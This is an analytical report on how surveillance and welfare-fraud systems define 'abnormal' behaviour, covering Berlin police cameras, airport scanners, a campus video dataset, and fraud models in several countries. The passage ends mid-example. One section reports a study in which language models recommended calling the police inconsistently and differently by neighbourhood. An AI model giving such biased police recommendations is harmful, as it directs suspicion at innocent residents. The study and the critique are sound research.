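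The interior ministry's budget report, *Beantwortung der Berichtsbitte aus der 91. Sitzung des Hauptausschusses vom 19.11.2025* (Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport, 2026), estimates that the buildings project will cost €1.76 million for equipment and €355,000 for operation in 2026 and 2027. It schedules test runs from December 2026 to February 2027 and trial operation until November 2027, so evidence about the loitering entry will not be available for some time.

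### Lying down at Kottbusser Tor

The hotspot project is further along. Its first site is Kottbusser Tor, a roundabout above an underground station with an open drug scene. Schwarzbeck (2026) reports in *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle* that 30 cameras have been running there since 28 October. Siebert (2026), in *So erkennen die neuen KI-Kameras am Kriminalitätshotspot Kottbusser Tor Gewalt*, instead reports that live operation began in November, with a four-week trial phase.

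adesso SE won the contract for €2.36 million, according to Polizei Berlin's award notice, *PolBln 057_26 KI-Videoschutz kbO EU* (2026). *KI-Videoüberwachung an kriminalitätsbelasteten Orten (kbO) und an Liegenschaften* (2026), a written answer to parliament from the Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport, lists an investment of €1.89 million at Kottbusser Tor alone and running costs of about €349,000 a year. The ministry planned to add Warschauer Brücke by the end of 2026, and Alexanderplatz and Görlitzer Park in 2027.

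The system draws a kind of stick figure over each person, compares the person's posture and movement with training examples, and also takes the rest of the picture into account. If the match is close enough, a monitor lights up in the control room and an officer decides what to do (Schwarzbeck, 2026, *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte*). The software therefore learns from examples how to recognise an event, but people decide which events it should report.

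According to *Verdrängung der Schwächsten* (Schwarzbeck, 2026), the software currently flags two behaviours, movement that suggests an assault and a person lying down, which is not an offence. Police recorded about 3,400 offences at Kottbusser Tor in 2025, of which 461 were assaults.

The ministry's reason for the second event is that a person on the ground may need help quickly. This is a serious concern at an open drug scene, where someone may have overdosed. But Schwarzbeck reports that most people who lie down at Kottbusser Tor are homeless. Lying on the pavement is a fairly good sign of an emergency for someone who has a home. Schwarzbeck watched a man get up from a mattress on the pavement, urinate into a bottle and lie down again, which was an ordinary evening for him. The rule takes the habits of housed people as its standard, so a system that applies it around the clock will tend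 to direct the police's attention towards people who sleep outside. A man who had been homeless for four years told Schwarzbeck that once somebody calls the police, the homeless person always ends up as the culprit. One man's experience can't show how often that happens, but it explains why an alarm meant as help may be unwelcome.

The law doesn't specify which behaviours the system may report. The ministry disclosed the two categories only in reply to a question from a Green member of parliament. In Mannheim, where a similar trial has run since 2018, the software is supposed to distinguish fifteen listed categories.

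At the public launch, the system detected a staged fight. This doesn't show how often friends wrestling in fun would set it off, or how many alarms come from people asleep. The ministry plans no outside scientific study because, it says, the product is established and has many other customers. The police and the supplier will judge its performance together. But an established product can still perform badly on a particular square, and the supplier has an interest in the result. The Greens and the Left have gone to court over the police law. In October, both were exploring a coalition with the Social Democrats, and the three parties agreed on a 2028 evaluation of video surveillance.

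Some ideas about conduct enter even earlier, when developers make the training examples. Schabacher and Spallinger (2025), in *Human Activity Recognition*, describe an earlier test at Berlin's Südkreuz station, where software was supposed to recognise situations such as a person lying down or a group suddenly scattering. No training data existed, so actors performed the scenes for the cameras. The software therefore learned to recognise dangerous situations as the actors and their directors imagined them. Schabacher and Spallinger argue that such trials have to establish what counts as deviant behaviour before they can detect it. They also point out that German data protection rules force officials to spell out choices that remain largely invisible in other countries. The main advantage of a written list is that people can read it and object to it, as Schrader and the hackers did with the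 Berlin entries.

### Two buttons for every body

For years, airport body scanners in the United States relied on a template of the human body that few travellers knew about. The scanner bounced millimetre waves off a traveller, and software used the template to look for anything that didn't belong on the body. An officer of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) supplied part of the template by looking at the traveller and pressing a button for male or female. The software then marked any unexpected shape, which the TSA called an "anomaly", with a coloured box on a generic outline.

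Sasha Costanza-Chock, a design scholar who is transgender and non-binary, describes the result in *Design Justice* (2020). At Detroit's airport in 2017, an officer pressed the female button, and the screen highlighted Costanza-Chock's groin. If the officer had pressed the male button, the machine would have highlighted the chest instead. Either button set off an alarm for a traveller with breasts and a penis, and the alarm led to a search by hand.

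This is closer to anomaly detection than the Berlin lists are, because the software reports departures from an expected shape. But the manufacturer had divided bodies into two kinds, rather than simply measuring a population to find its common shapes. The design therefore made anyone who belonged to neither kind an anomaly, and more data on men and women would not have solved the problem.

Waldron and Medina of ProPublica, a US news organisation, reported in 2019 that about 5 per cent of civil rights complaints against the TSA over several years concerned the screening of transgender people, who make up roughly 1 per cent of the population or less. Complaints are a poor measure of false alarms, since many people never complain and some complaints are about an officer's manner. But these figures suggest that the problem affected more than a few travellers.

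Hair and headwear can also set off false alarms. GAO reported in 2014 that turbans, wigs and a traveller's body mass index could affect the false alarm rate, and Black women later told ProPublica that officers regularly searched their braids, twists or natural hair after a scan. Thick hair and folded cloth can show up as a hidden object on a scan, so a designer has to decide how much of either to tolerate. A designer who has mostly tested short or loose hair will tolerate too little. In 2022 GAO found that the TSA didn't collect the data on extra screening referrals needed to check for discrimination, so nobody can say how large the difference between groups was.

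In March 2022 the TSA announced that it would replace the software with a version that does not require anyone to select a passenger's sex. It promised greater accuracy and fewer searches of sensitive areas. The change removed a norm that had seemed technically necessary, which suggests that the norm had been a design choice. The change did not in itself address turbans or braids.

### Wheelchairs on a campus path

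One of the most widely used datasets for comparing video anomaly detectors comes from the University of California San Diego (UCSD), whose researchers pointed fixed cameras at two campus walkways. According to the dataset's page, normal video contains only pedestrians, and abnormal events come from non-pedestrians on the walkways or unusual patterns of walking. The page lists cyclists, skaters, small carts and people crossing the grass as common examples, then adds that the cameras also recorded a few people in wheelchairs.

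The page mentions wheelchair users in its account of abnormal events and not in its account of normal ones, though it doesn't explicitly call them abnormal. This shows no sign of hostility. The researchers wanted natural events rather than staged ones, and wheelchairs were rare on those paths. But the abnormal category also includes vehicles that arguably shouldn't be on a walkway, so it mixes what was rare with what was out of place, even though wheelchair users have as much right to the path as people walking on it.

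The labels matter because researchers score detectors against them. The training clips show only normal scenes, while the test clips contain both normal and abnormal ones. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the ranking score that Ceccon and colleagues used. Here it measures how often a frame labelled abnormal gets a higher anomaly score than one labelled normal.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the abnormal frames show a wheelchair. One detector ranks every abnormal frame above every normal one, so its AUC is 1. Another does equally well on bicycles and carts but treats wheelchair users like other pedestrians, so their frames outrank a normal frame only half the time:

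AUC = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

A disabled person would prefer the second detector, but it ranks lower, so a researcher who keeps the highest-scoring version will discard it. The actual share of wheelchair frames is small, so the effect on any published ranking is probably small.

Correcting the test labels would not be enough. The training footage would also have to include wheelchairs, because a detector trained without them would probably still give them high anomaly scores. Few commercial cameras are likely to run on a model trained on these few dozen clips. The dataset influences surveillance more indirectly, through the methods researchers chose for their performance on it and through the habit of treating whatever is rare on a path as the thing to find.

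### Should someone call the police?

A user can show a general-purpose language model a video and ask what to do, without giving it a list of abnormal behaviors or a baseline of normal ones. The model's answer draws on what it learned about suspicious behavior from its training text and from people's ratings of its replies. Jain, Calacci and Wilson tested this in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024). They used videos that owners of Amazon Ring home cameras had shared online, and asked GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police.

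About 39 per cent of the videos showed a crime. The models almost always said that no crime was happening or gave an ambiguous answer, yet they recommended calling the police for 20 to 45 per cent of the videos. Those rates are alarming because the recommendations matched the actual crimes poorly. One plausible explanation is that developers trained the models to avoid accusing people of crimes but paid less attention to what the models advised.

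The researchers also compared results by neighbourhood, though the models weren't given that information. After controlling for other factors, they found that some models were less likely to recommend calling the police in areas where most residents were white. Models also mentioned delivery workers more often in mostly white areas, and burglary tools or someone casing the property more often in areas with more residents of colour. The skin tone of the people in the videos made no significant difference, so a developer who tested only for that would have concluded that the models were fair. The models must have responded to something else in the videos, perhaps the houses or the street.

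All three models are several generations old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. The inconsistency is harder to dismiss, because it comes from asking a model for a judgement without saying which standard to use. The Berlin specification at least states that loitering is suspicious, whereas an outsider has to infer a language model's standard from hundreds of answers, and that standard may change with the next version.

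### From the average to the proper

Philosophers and historians studied this mixture of description and judgement long before software existed. In *The Normal and the Pathological*, first published in 1943, the French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem traces the word "anomaly" to the Greek *omalos*, meaning even or smooth. An anomaly is therefore an unevenness. Medical writers wrongly derived the word from *nomos*, meaning law, and so took it to imply lawlessness. For Canguilhem, "anomaly" properly describes a fact, while "abnormal" expresses a judgement based on a value. A person whose heart is on the right has an anomaly, and whether it is also an illness depends on how that person is able to live.

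In *The Taming of Chance* (1990), the philosopher Ian Hacking explains how the two meanings came together in the nineteenth century. Doctors used "normal" for the healthy state of an organ. Auguste Comte extended this use to society, where the normal state became something to strive for. Meanwhile, statisticians were fitting bell curves to human measurements, and Francis Galton used "normal" for the middle of the curve, which he regarded as mediocre and wanted to improve upon. Hacking argues that because "normal" can mean both how things are and how they ought to be at once, a speaker can move from one to the other without justifying the step.

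The UCSD dataset fits this account well. Most people on the path walked, so walking counted as normal and everything else was grouped with the carts. The Berlin specification fits it less well, because it cites no figures on how long people usually stand outside a town hall. Its drafters started from an idea of what a person with honest business does. The scanner's designers also started from an idea, that bodies come in two kinds, and the measurements came afterwards. In both cases, technical vocabulary made a judgement sound like a measurement.

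### Is an anomaly a third category?

Aradau and Blanke think the older vocabulary of enemies and risky abnormal people no longer describes what security agencies do. On their account, the agencies' software now produces anomalies, which are defined by their dissimilarity from other data. They see anomalies as additional to the normal and the abnormal, and identify three forms: dots in space, spikes in time and nodes in a network. Their evidence includes documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the British government's case for bulk surveillance powers, and computer scientists' surveys of detection methods.

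The late filer in the worked example fits this claim. The filer belongs to no stigmatised category, and no official needs a theory of what is wrong with filing late. An analyst can receive the flag first and look for its meaning afterwards. But the cases in this section support the claim only in part.

| System | What produces the flag | Is it dissimilarity? | Where the norm enters |
|---|---|---|---|
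| Berlin's guarded buildings | A match with a listed event | No | The wording of the list |
| Kottbusser Tor | Resemblance to examples of fights and people lying down | No, it is similarity | The choice of events and examples |
| Body scanner | Departure from a male or female template | Yes | The division into two templates |
| Detector trained on UCSD video | Departure from footage of people walking | Yes | The choice of footage and the test labels |
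| Language model | The model's answer to a question | No | Training text and people's ratings |

In three of the five systems, the software compares people with an idea of bad or worrying behaviour, which is what "abnormal" ordinarily means. In the other two, it measures how much people differ from a baseline, but someone had already built that baseline around a norm. The travellers singled out by the scanner had faced suspicion long before it was built, although its way of calculating an anomaly was new.

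Aradau and Blanke's claim is strongest for the case they were writing about, intelligence agencies that search huge collections of data for patterns nobody has specified. They also acknowledge in a note, citing Anthony Amicelle's work on financial policing, that different ideas of normality can operate side by side. The third category is useful as a description of a calculation, but an institution that uses the calculation has not necessarily stopped judging people, because someone still chose the baseline and someone will interpret the flag.

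### A prompt to look

Defenders of these systems reply that a flag is only a prompt for a person to look, not a verdict. Berlin's police law forbids software from triggering official measures automatically, and the specification for the guarded buildings requires an operator to confirm any action. An officer who sees a man asleep on his mattress can close the alarm, and the man may never know about it. Burkard Dregger, a Christian Democrat, told the June hearing about an example he had seen demonstrated in Stuttgart, in which a man ran through a crowd with a machete and officers on the square reached him within 60 seconds. Many unnecessary checks may be worth accepting if the alternative is that nobody looks.

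The reply works best where an officer can dismiss an alarm easily and has no power to act without further evidence. At Kottbusser Tor, officers do have that power. It is a weapons-ban zone, where police may check people without any specific cause, so an officer who sees nothing wrong on the screen can still send a patrol to ask for papers. Schwarzbeck expects officers to be inclined to do this because people tend to trust software, though he has no figures from Berlin. Officers couldn't easily dismiss the airport scanner's alarm, since they had to resolve it with a search. The language models' output went beyond a prompt because it was a recommendation to call the police.

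Even if a look from an officer is harmless, the system's categories affect who gets looked at. The Berlin system's two categories, fights and people lying down, don't include theft, so it will prompt officers to look at people who sleep on the square but not at people who steal there. The ministry plans to evaluate the deployments that the system triggers. If it also published how many alarms officers dismissed in each category, Berliners could see how often people flagged for lying down needed help.

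## What happened when welfare agencies scored claimants for fraud?

Berlin's police have no results yet, but several welfare agencies have scored claimants for years, and journalists, campaigners and one government department have published figures on whom their systems flagged. Most of these systems are risk models, but Denmark also uses an anomaly detector, which compares claimants with something close to a norm of family life.

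### Who is really single?

Denmark pays extra child allowance to single parents and a supplement to single pensioners. Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays these benefits, looks for undeclared partners with a detector called Really Single. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024), which draws on interviews and on redacted documents from the authority, identifies the detector as an isolation forest. The known inputs include marital status, income, past cohabitation, length of stay in the area and the country, and a housing score that reflects floor area and number of rooms. Housing and residence strongly affected the result.

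Amnesty International infers that the detector will tend to pick out people who live alone in a large home and people who share a small home with many others. Either pattern could be a clue to an undeclared partner. But a widow who stays in the family house also fits the first, and a pensioner who lives with children and grandchildren may fit the second. Officials gave the example of 20 adults registered in a two-room flat, which few people would object to checking. An isolation forest, though, flags the households least like the rest and has no fixed limit for crowding, so it could also flag a family of seven.

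A 2022 study that Amnesty International cites found that 3 per cent of older people from the Danish majority lived in extended families, compared with 14 per cent of older Arabs, 22 per cent of older people from Turkey and 41 per cent of those from Pakistan. A detector that treats crowded homes as outliers would probably flag these minorities more often, but nobody outside the authority has been able to measure any disparity. GIJN's *How We Did It*, Amnesty's own account of its methods, reports that the authority said it held no demographic data on the people it scored and that it overwrites its records of high-risk cases. The charge that this detector discriminates is therefore based on its design.

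Flagged people go on a list for caseworkers or municipalities to investigate. In 2023, 54 per cent of the Really Single cases the control unit opened turned out to be legitimate. Amnesty International responds that the authority must ensure that false positives do not occur, a demand no screening system could meet. If something was wrong in the other 46 per cent, that would be a high success rate for fraud screening. It is hard to know how much the detector contributed to that rate, because the figure covers only cases the unit opened and there is no random sample of single claimants for comparison.

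Being investigated can be unpleasant because the rule on cohabitation is vague. Under the authority's guidelines, there are no fixed boundaries between single and cohabiting, and two people can count as cohabiting without being in a relationship. An official at a Danish organisation for older people told Amnesty International that pensioners had received letters asking whether they ate together every day or did practical tasks for each other. One man said his municipality had suggested that he register as separated because his disabled wife had moved to a nursing home. Nothing links his case to the detector. Danish officials were applying a norm of family life themselves, and would still have to if the authority switched the software off, because the benefit depends on being single.

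A second system, Model Abroad, looks for people who have left Denmark without telling the authority. This risk model's inputs include citizenship, border crossings, property and bank accounts. It estimates how strong a person's ties are to countries outside the European Economic Area, and staff focused their search on people with medium or strong ties. Amnesty International calls this direct discrimination.

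The authority replies that ties to Denmark count for more than ties abroad, and that the model flags only people whose ties to Denmark are weak or absent and whose ties abroad are at least medium. It says citizenship carries little weight and can never produce more than a weak tie by itself. If so, a foreign passport alone cannot trigger a flag, but a foreign citizen may still get a higher score than a Danish citizen with the same travel, property and bank records. The authority also denies that its models have discriminatory structures built into them, and says a caseworker reviews each case before it takes any action.

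A third Danish model looks for sham jobs that people use to qualify for maternity pay. It was trained on only about 30 known cases, all from 2016. If investigators that year concentrated on low-paid women, the model could have been trained to single them out too. Amnesty International could find no figures on how well it performs.

### Advances on Universal Credit

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes. New claimants can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. After the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began to accept these requests online, the National Audit Office counted about 100,000 suspected frauds, worth between £98 million and £147 million, in a year and a half. DWP introduced its fraud-scoring model in 2021. Its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the model as a supervised classifier,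 which makes it a risk model.

When the model flags a request, an employee approves or declines it. The employee doesn't see the score or learn that the model flagged the request, and also reviews some requests that the model scored as low-risk. Requests that staff approve after a referral have a median delay of one day. Claimants can ask again after a refusal, which doesn't automatically end the underlying claim.

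The department first examined the model for bias in February 2024, and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It did not cover race or sex, and the department had blacked out which groups the model referred more often. The department said it had no immediate concerns about discrimination because a human always makes the decision.

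Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and that the department promised to publish more. The result was DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred people in different groups and how often those referrals were correct, counting a referral as correct if staff then refused the advance.

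| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
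| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The nationality figures resemble the late-filing example, in which the groups had equal precision but different flag rates. Referrals of foreign nationals were about as accurate as those of UK nationals, but the model made more than twice as many per request, so it also made more than twice as many wrong ones per request. People aged 55 to 65 fared worse, because the model referred them nearly three times as often as the comparison group and was right much less often.

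The figure of 49 for people over 65 comes from only 0.1 per cent of the data, so it is imprecise. Few people of that age receive Universal Credit, since they can get it only through a partner or by transferring from an older benefit. The model's training data probably included few honest claimants like them.

Disabled people's organisations had feared that fraud software singled out disabled people. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes an investigation that the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began in 2021 with Foxglove, a legal campaign group. They dropped the case three years later, after finding no proof that the risk-scoring system they had looked into decided anyone's claim. The published figures show that the advances model was much less likely to refer people who reported an illness than people who didn't. However, reporting an illness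 on a form isn't the same as being disabled in law, and Foxglove still suspects that other systems treat disabled people unfairly.

The department attributes the disparities to fraudsters lying about who they are. If a gang invents young, single claimants, real young, single claimants will resemble the fake ones without being any more dishonest than other people. This is plausible for the two youngest groups, whose referrals were also more often correct, but it can't explain the disparities for the older groups. The department concedes that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and promises to retrain it.

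Its test for a good result is also too easy to pass, because the two ratios only have to be on the same side of 1. Couples pass because both rates were lower for them than for single people. But the model referred couples only slightly less often, while their referrals were correct only about a quarter as often, so it was referring far too many couples for the amount of fraud that staff found among them.

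The assessment does not cover sex or ethnicity because too few of the people referred had answered the optional questions. The department analyses such answers only if at least 70 per cent respond. In evidence to the Public Accounts Committee, Amnesty International warned that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. The measure of correctness can also mislead, because refusals count as successes for the model even if they happen because staff are more suspicious of some applicants or because some honest applicants can't produce documents in time.

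Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* also reports disparities in several of the department's pilot models. The civil liberties group estimates that the advances model scores around a million people a year.

### What the advances model saved

According to the fairness assessment, the model contributed to a fall of more than half in estimated advances fraud. A later letter to parliament, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) dates to December 2025, suggests that the contribution was small. Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) reported in April that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals. Estimated losses on advances fell from between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 to between nothing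 and £60 million in 2024–25. The department attributes much more of the prevented fraud to its other controls than to the model. When Trendall asked whether the savings had exceeded the model's cost, the department didn't answer directly, so the model could have cost more than it saved.

The department's main defence is that fraud was 2.9 times as common among the requests the model referred as in a random sample. But the sample contained equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk requests, and in such a sample fraud can be at most twice as common among the high-risk requests as it is overall. The department presumably adjusted the sample to resemble all requests, though the assessment doesn't explain how.

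It doesn't give the model's precision either, but a rough upper limit can be estimated. The department paid out £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25 and lost at most £60 million of it, or 7.5 per cent, to fraud and error. If the share of bad requests is similar to the share of money lost, a model 2.9 times as good as chance would be right in at most about 22 per cent of its referrals, and roughly four in five of the people it referred would have been entitled to their advance.

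### No further action

In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain after Brexit, closed its inquiry into the model. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA says that classified information from the department satisfied it that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". It concluded that the safeguards were effective and that the citizens it protects faced no increased risk of disadvantage.

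The authority saw evidence that the public can't see, so its finding deserves some weight. But the model could still refer foreign nationals 2.27 times as often because of proxies, such as a short work history in Britain. The two findings are also compatible because the department's figure covers all foreign nationals, whereas the authority is responsible only for citizens of the European Union, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, whom the model may refer less often than other foreigners.

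In October a Conservative MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and at what rates by protected characteristic. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it doesn't use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. This may be literally true, because a check on an advance isn't necessarily a fraud investigation, but the reply didn't mention the advances model and gave no figures. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, and that staff would again make the decisions.

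### Parents of sick children in Sweden

Sweden compensates parents who miss work to look after a sick child. From 2013 the Social Insurance Agency scored applicants with a risk model, and a high enough score automatically led to an investigation for suspected intentional cheating. The agency has never disclosed the inputs. It also refused to give journalists data on the results. Its supervisory authority, which had studied the model, gave them the data behind that study.

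Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, produced with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, analyses 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model selected 5,082 of the people investigated, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases make this the most informative data on any welfare system discussed here, because they give an estimate of how often each group made mistakes.

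| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of selection | Relative likelihood of selection with no mistake | Relative precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background | Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree | University degree | 3.31 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below the median | Income above the median | 2.97 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

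The result for women is the hardest to defend. Women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, but the model selected them more often and was slightly less precise when it did.

For people with a foreign background, the measures conflict. The model was more precise for them, so an official concerned about wasted investigations might say it treated them well. But innocent members of the group were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated. To see how both can be true, suppose two groups each contain 900 people who have made no mistake. The model flags 50 people in the first group, 30 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 10 of them correctly. Precision is higher in the first group, at 60 per cent against 50 per cent, but the model has also flagged twice as many innocent people there, 20 compared with 10.

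These ratios compare small risks. The model selected about half a per cent of the 977,730 people who applied that year, so most innocent people in every group were not selected. The data are also nine years old, and the journalists couldn't combine traits to see how the model treated, for example, women with a foreign background.

The agency later designed its own fairness test. A group fails the first step only if its share of the people selected is double or half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse Reports calculates that a model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass. When the journalists applied the test to the 2017 data, only people with higher education failed the first step, because the model selected so few of them. That group passed the second step, so the agency would have had no reason to change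 the model.

The agency justified its secrecy partly by saying that fraud in this benefit is widespread. It estimates that it wrongly pays out 1.3 billion kronor a year (about €113 million), 800 million of it because of deliberate cheating. But the caseworkers who checked the random sample behind that estimate never established whether anyone had meant to cheat. The agency classed an application as fraudulent if it contained two or more wrongly paid days, so nearly a quarter of the faulty applications counted as fraud. With a cut-off of four days, the share would have been just over 6 per cent. Court records also suggest that proven fraud is much rarer than suspected fraud. The agency investigated 5,520 suspected cases in 2022 and sent 1,686 to the police. The following year, prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, which included 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains.

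The agency didn't dispute the journalists' calculations. It argued that being selected is no disadvantage, because an investigator makes the decision and people who are entitled to the benefit receive it.

Sweden's data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, the welfare agency stopped using the model during the inspection, and the data protection authority closed the case in November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful. The agency said it had wanted to check the model against the EU's new AI law. It has no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now send it data on absences. A record of whether a parent was at work on a given day bears directly on the claim, whereas a risk score only indicates that the parent resembles people who made mistakes before.

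### From a flag to a debt

Until 2021, Rotterdam used a risk model trained on past investigations to choose which recipients of social assistance to re-examine. Its 315 inputs included age, sex and command of Dutch. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and could test what raised a score, but they never learned whether the people with high scores had broken any rules. They could therefore show that the model treated groups differently, but not how often it was wrong about them. Amsterdam later tried to build a fair model for the same purpose.

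The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was a separate affair and only partly about software. The national tax authority ran the benefit and used a risk model to select claims. The model used Dutch nationality as an input and gave higher scores to applicants without it. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law journal article on welfare fraud detection, cites a finding that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely to come under suspicion.

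Most of the harm came after parents were flagged. The tax authority accused as many as 30,000 parents of fraud and demanded that they repay their benefits and pay fines. Parents had to prove their innocence without being told which documents were missing, and their appeals took a very long time. The government could show no evidence of wrongful intent in 94 per cent of cases. Authorities took more than 1,600 children from affected families into foster care, though that count doesn't show how many of the removals the accusations caused.

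Officials hid how the system worked and misled parliament, and the government resigned in January 2021. Removing nationality from the model might have spread the accusations more evenly, but innocent parents would still have had to pay back money they didn't have. SyRI, another Dutch fraud-detection system, ended after a court ruled it unlawful.

Michigan's unemployment agency used the simplest system, MiDAS, which had the worst error rate. The agency introduced the $47 million system in 2013 and laid off a third of its staff, including nearly the entire fraud unit. Gilman concludes that MiDAS used basic written rules to compare records and look for discrepancies, so it was neither an anomaly detector nor a risk model.

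One of its rules spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Suppose someone earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter and then loses the job. Spread over 13 weeks, that is $400 a week. The worker truthfully reports no earnings for each of the remaining nine weeks, and the software treats all nine reports as false. The rule treated a steady wage as normal, which is a poor assumption about people claiming unemployment benefit.

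MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many of these people had stopped claiming years before and had no reason to log in, and the agency sent them no email or letter. If they didn't answer, the software recorded fraud without human involvement. Between October 2013 and August 2015 the agency accused more than 40,000 people and demanded up to four times the original benefits, plus interest. Reviewers later examined about 22,000 of the decisions and found that 93 per cent did not involve fraud.

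Some people lost their homes, and the state criminally charged 186 people before dropping the charges. Gilman gives two figures for bankruptcies, more than a thousand in one place and over 11,000 in another, so the number is uncertain. Michigan stopped the automatic findings in 2015. In 2017 it passed a law requiring a human to take part and refunded $20.8 million.

Australia made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale. Its "robodebt" scheme sent automated debt notices to about 526,000 people between 2016 and 2020. A court found the scheme illegal, and the government agreed to refund more than 380,000 people.

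### The agencies' case

Agencies defend their systems mainly by saying that they recover money, that a human makes the decision, and that they choose cases better than the alternative. The figures for money recovered can mislead, because they include wrongful penalties until someone reverses them. Michigan's income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million a year, while most of the findings that reviewers later checked were wrong. Australia's scheme was supposed to save billions but ended with a net cost of A$2.37 billion. Britain's figure of under £5 million is more believable because it counts only money that staff declined to pay after reading the request.

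The claim about human decisions is strongest in Britain, where staff don't know which cases the model rated as risky and so can't simply defer to it. Michigan shows how much can go wrong without a human decision. But being selected can do harm even when a person makes the decision. One person in the Danish research compared living under the threat of a fraud investigation to having a gun always pointing at them, and honest people feel that fear too. Staff also make mistakes without a model. In a case with no known link to the advances model, DWP cancelled almost 200 fraud penalties issued between 2023 and 2025, citing procedural errors and insufficient evidence, according to Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026).

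The best argument for a model is that it lets an agency check fewer people. If DWP's referrals really are 2.9 times as likely as random checks to find fraud, the department would have to check 2.9 times as many people at random to find the same amount. Any group that the model refers less than 2.9 times as often as the average claimant would therefore face more checks if they were random. That includes foreign nationals, despite the disparity, but not people over 65. The argument works only if the agency uses the model to make fewer checks, rather than to find more people to check.

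Outperforming random selection is also a weak test. Before they had models, agencies relied on caseworkers' suspicions, tip-offs and simple rules, but the British and Swedish agencies have compared their models only with random selection. A model could be three times as good as random selection and still be worse than an experienced caseworker, though it could also be fairer. Copenhagen's fraud investigators told Amnesty International that they, too, treat a large household as a sign of fraud, so replacing the Danish detector with their judgement might leave the same families under suspicion.

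## Do investigations correct a detector's mistakes?

The Swedish agency had checked some applicants at random, and without those checks Lighthouse Reports could not have shown that women made no more mistakes than men. Most organisations have no such sample. They investigate the people their software flags and judge the software by what they find, so they learn nothing about the people they didn't investigate.

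### The cases nobody opened

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the established outcome of a case, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its example. A court tries to predict whether a defendant would miss the trial or commit another crime, but if the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done. The same problem has an older name in medicine, verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. If doctors order the definitive examination mainly for patients with a worrying result on a first test, their estimate of the first test's accuracy will be wrong.

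In the earlier example, investigating all 2,088 flagged people would find 90 wrongdoers. The agency's files would look the same whether the population contained 100 wrongdoers or 1,000, so the agency couldn't tell whether the system had caught 90 per cent of them or 9 per cent.

The agency also cannot safely assume that two people with similar records are alike when it checked only one of them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the decision-maker may have seen something that never entered the data. For example, a caseworker might have investigated only one of two people with identical files because of a remark made on the phone.

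Whether an investigation corrects a detector's mistakes depends on the kind of system. An anomaly detector trained without labels doesn't change when an investigator clears someone, so it may flag the same person again unless an analyst adjusts it. A risk model can learn from the results of investigations, but it has no results from places that nobody investigated.

### Two districts with the same crime

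A feedback loop arises when a system's flags decide where people look, and what they find there trains the system. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses such a loop using an urn model from probability theory. In the model, a police force has one officer and two districts, A and B. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every morning the force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

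Suppose that a visit to either district has a 50 per cent chance of uncovering a crime, and that the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first few days might go like this:

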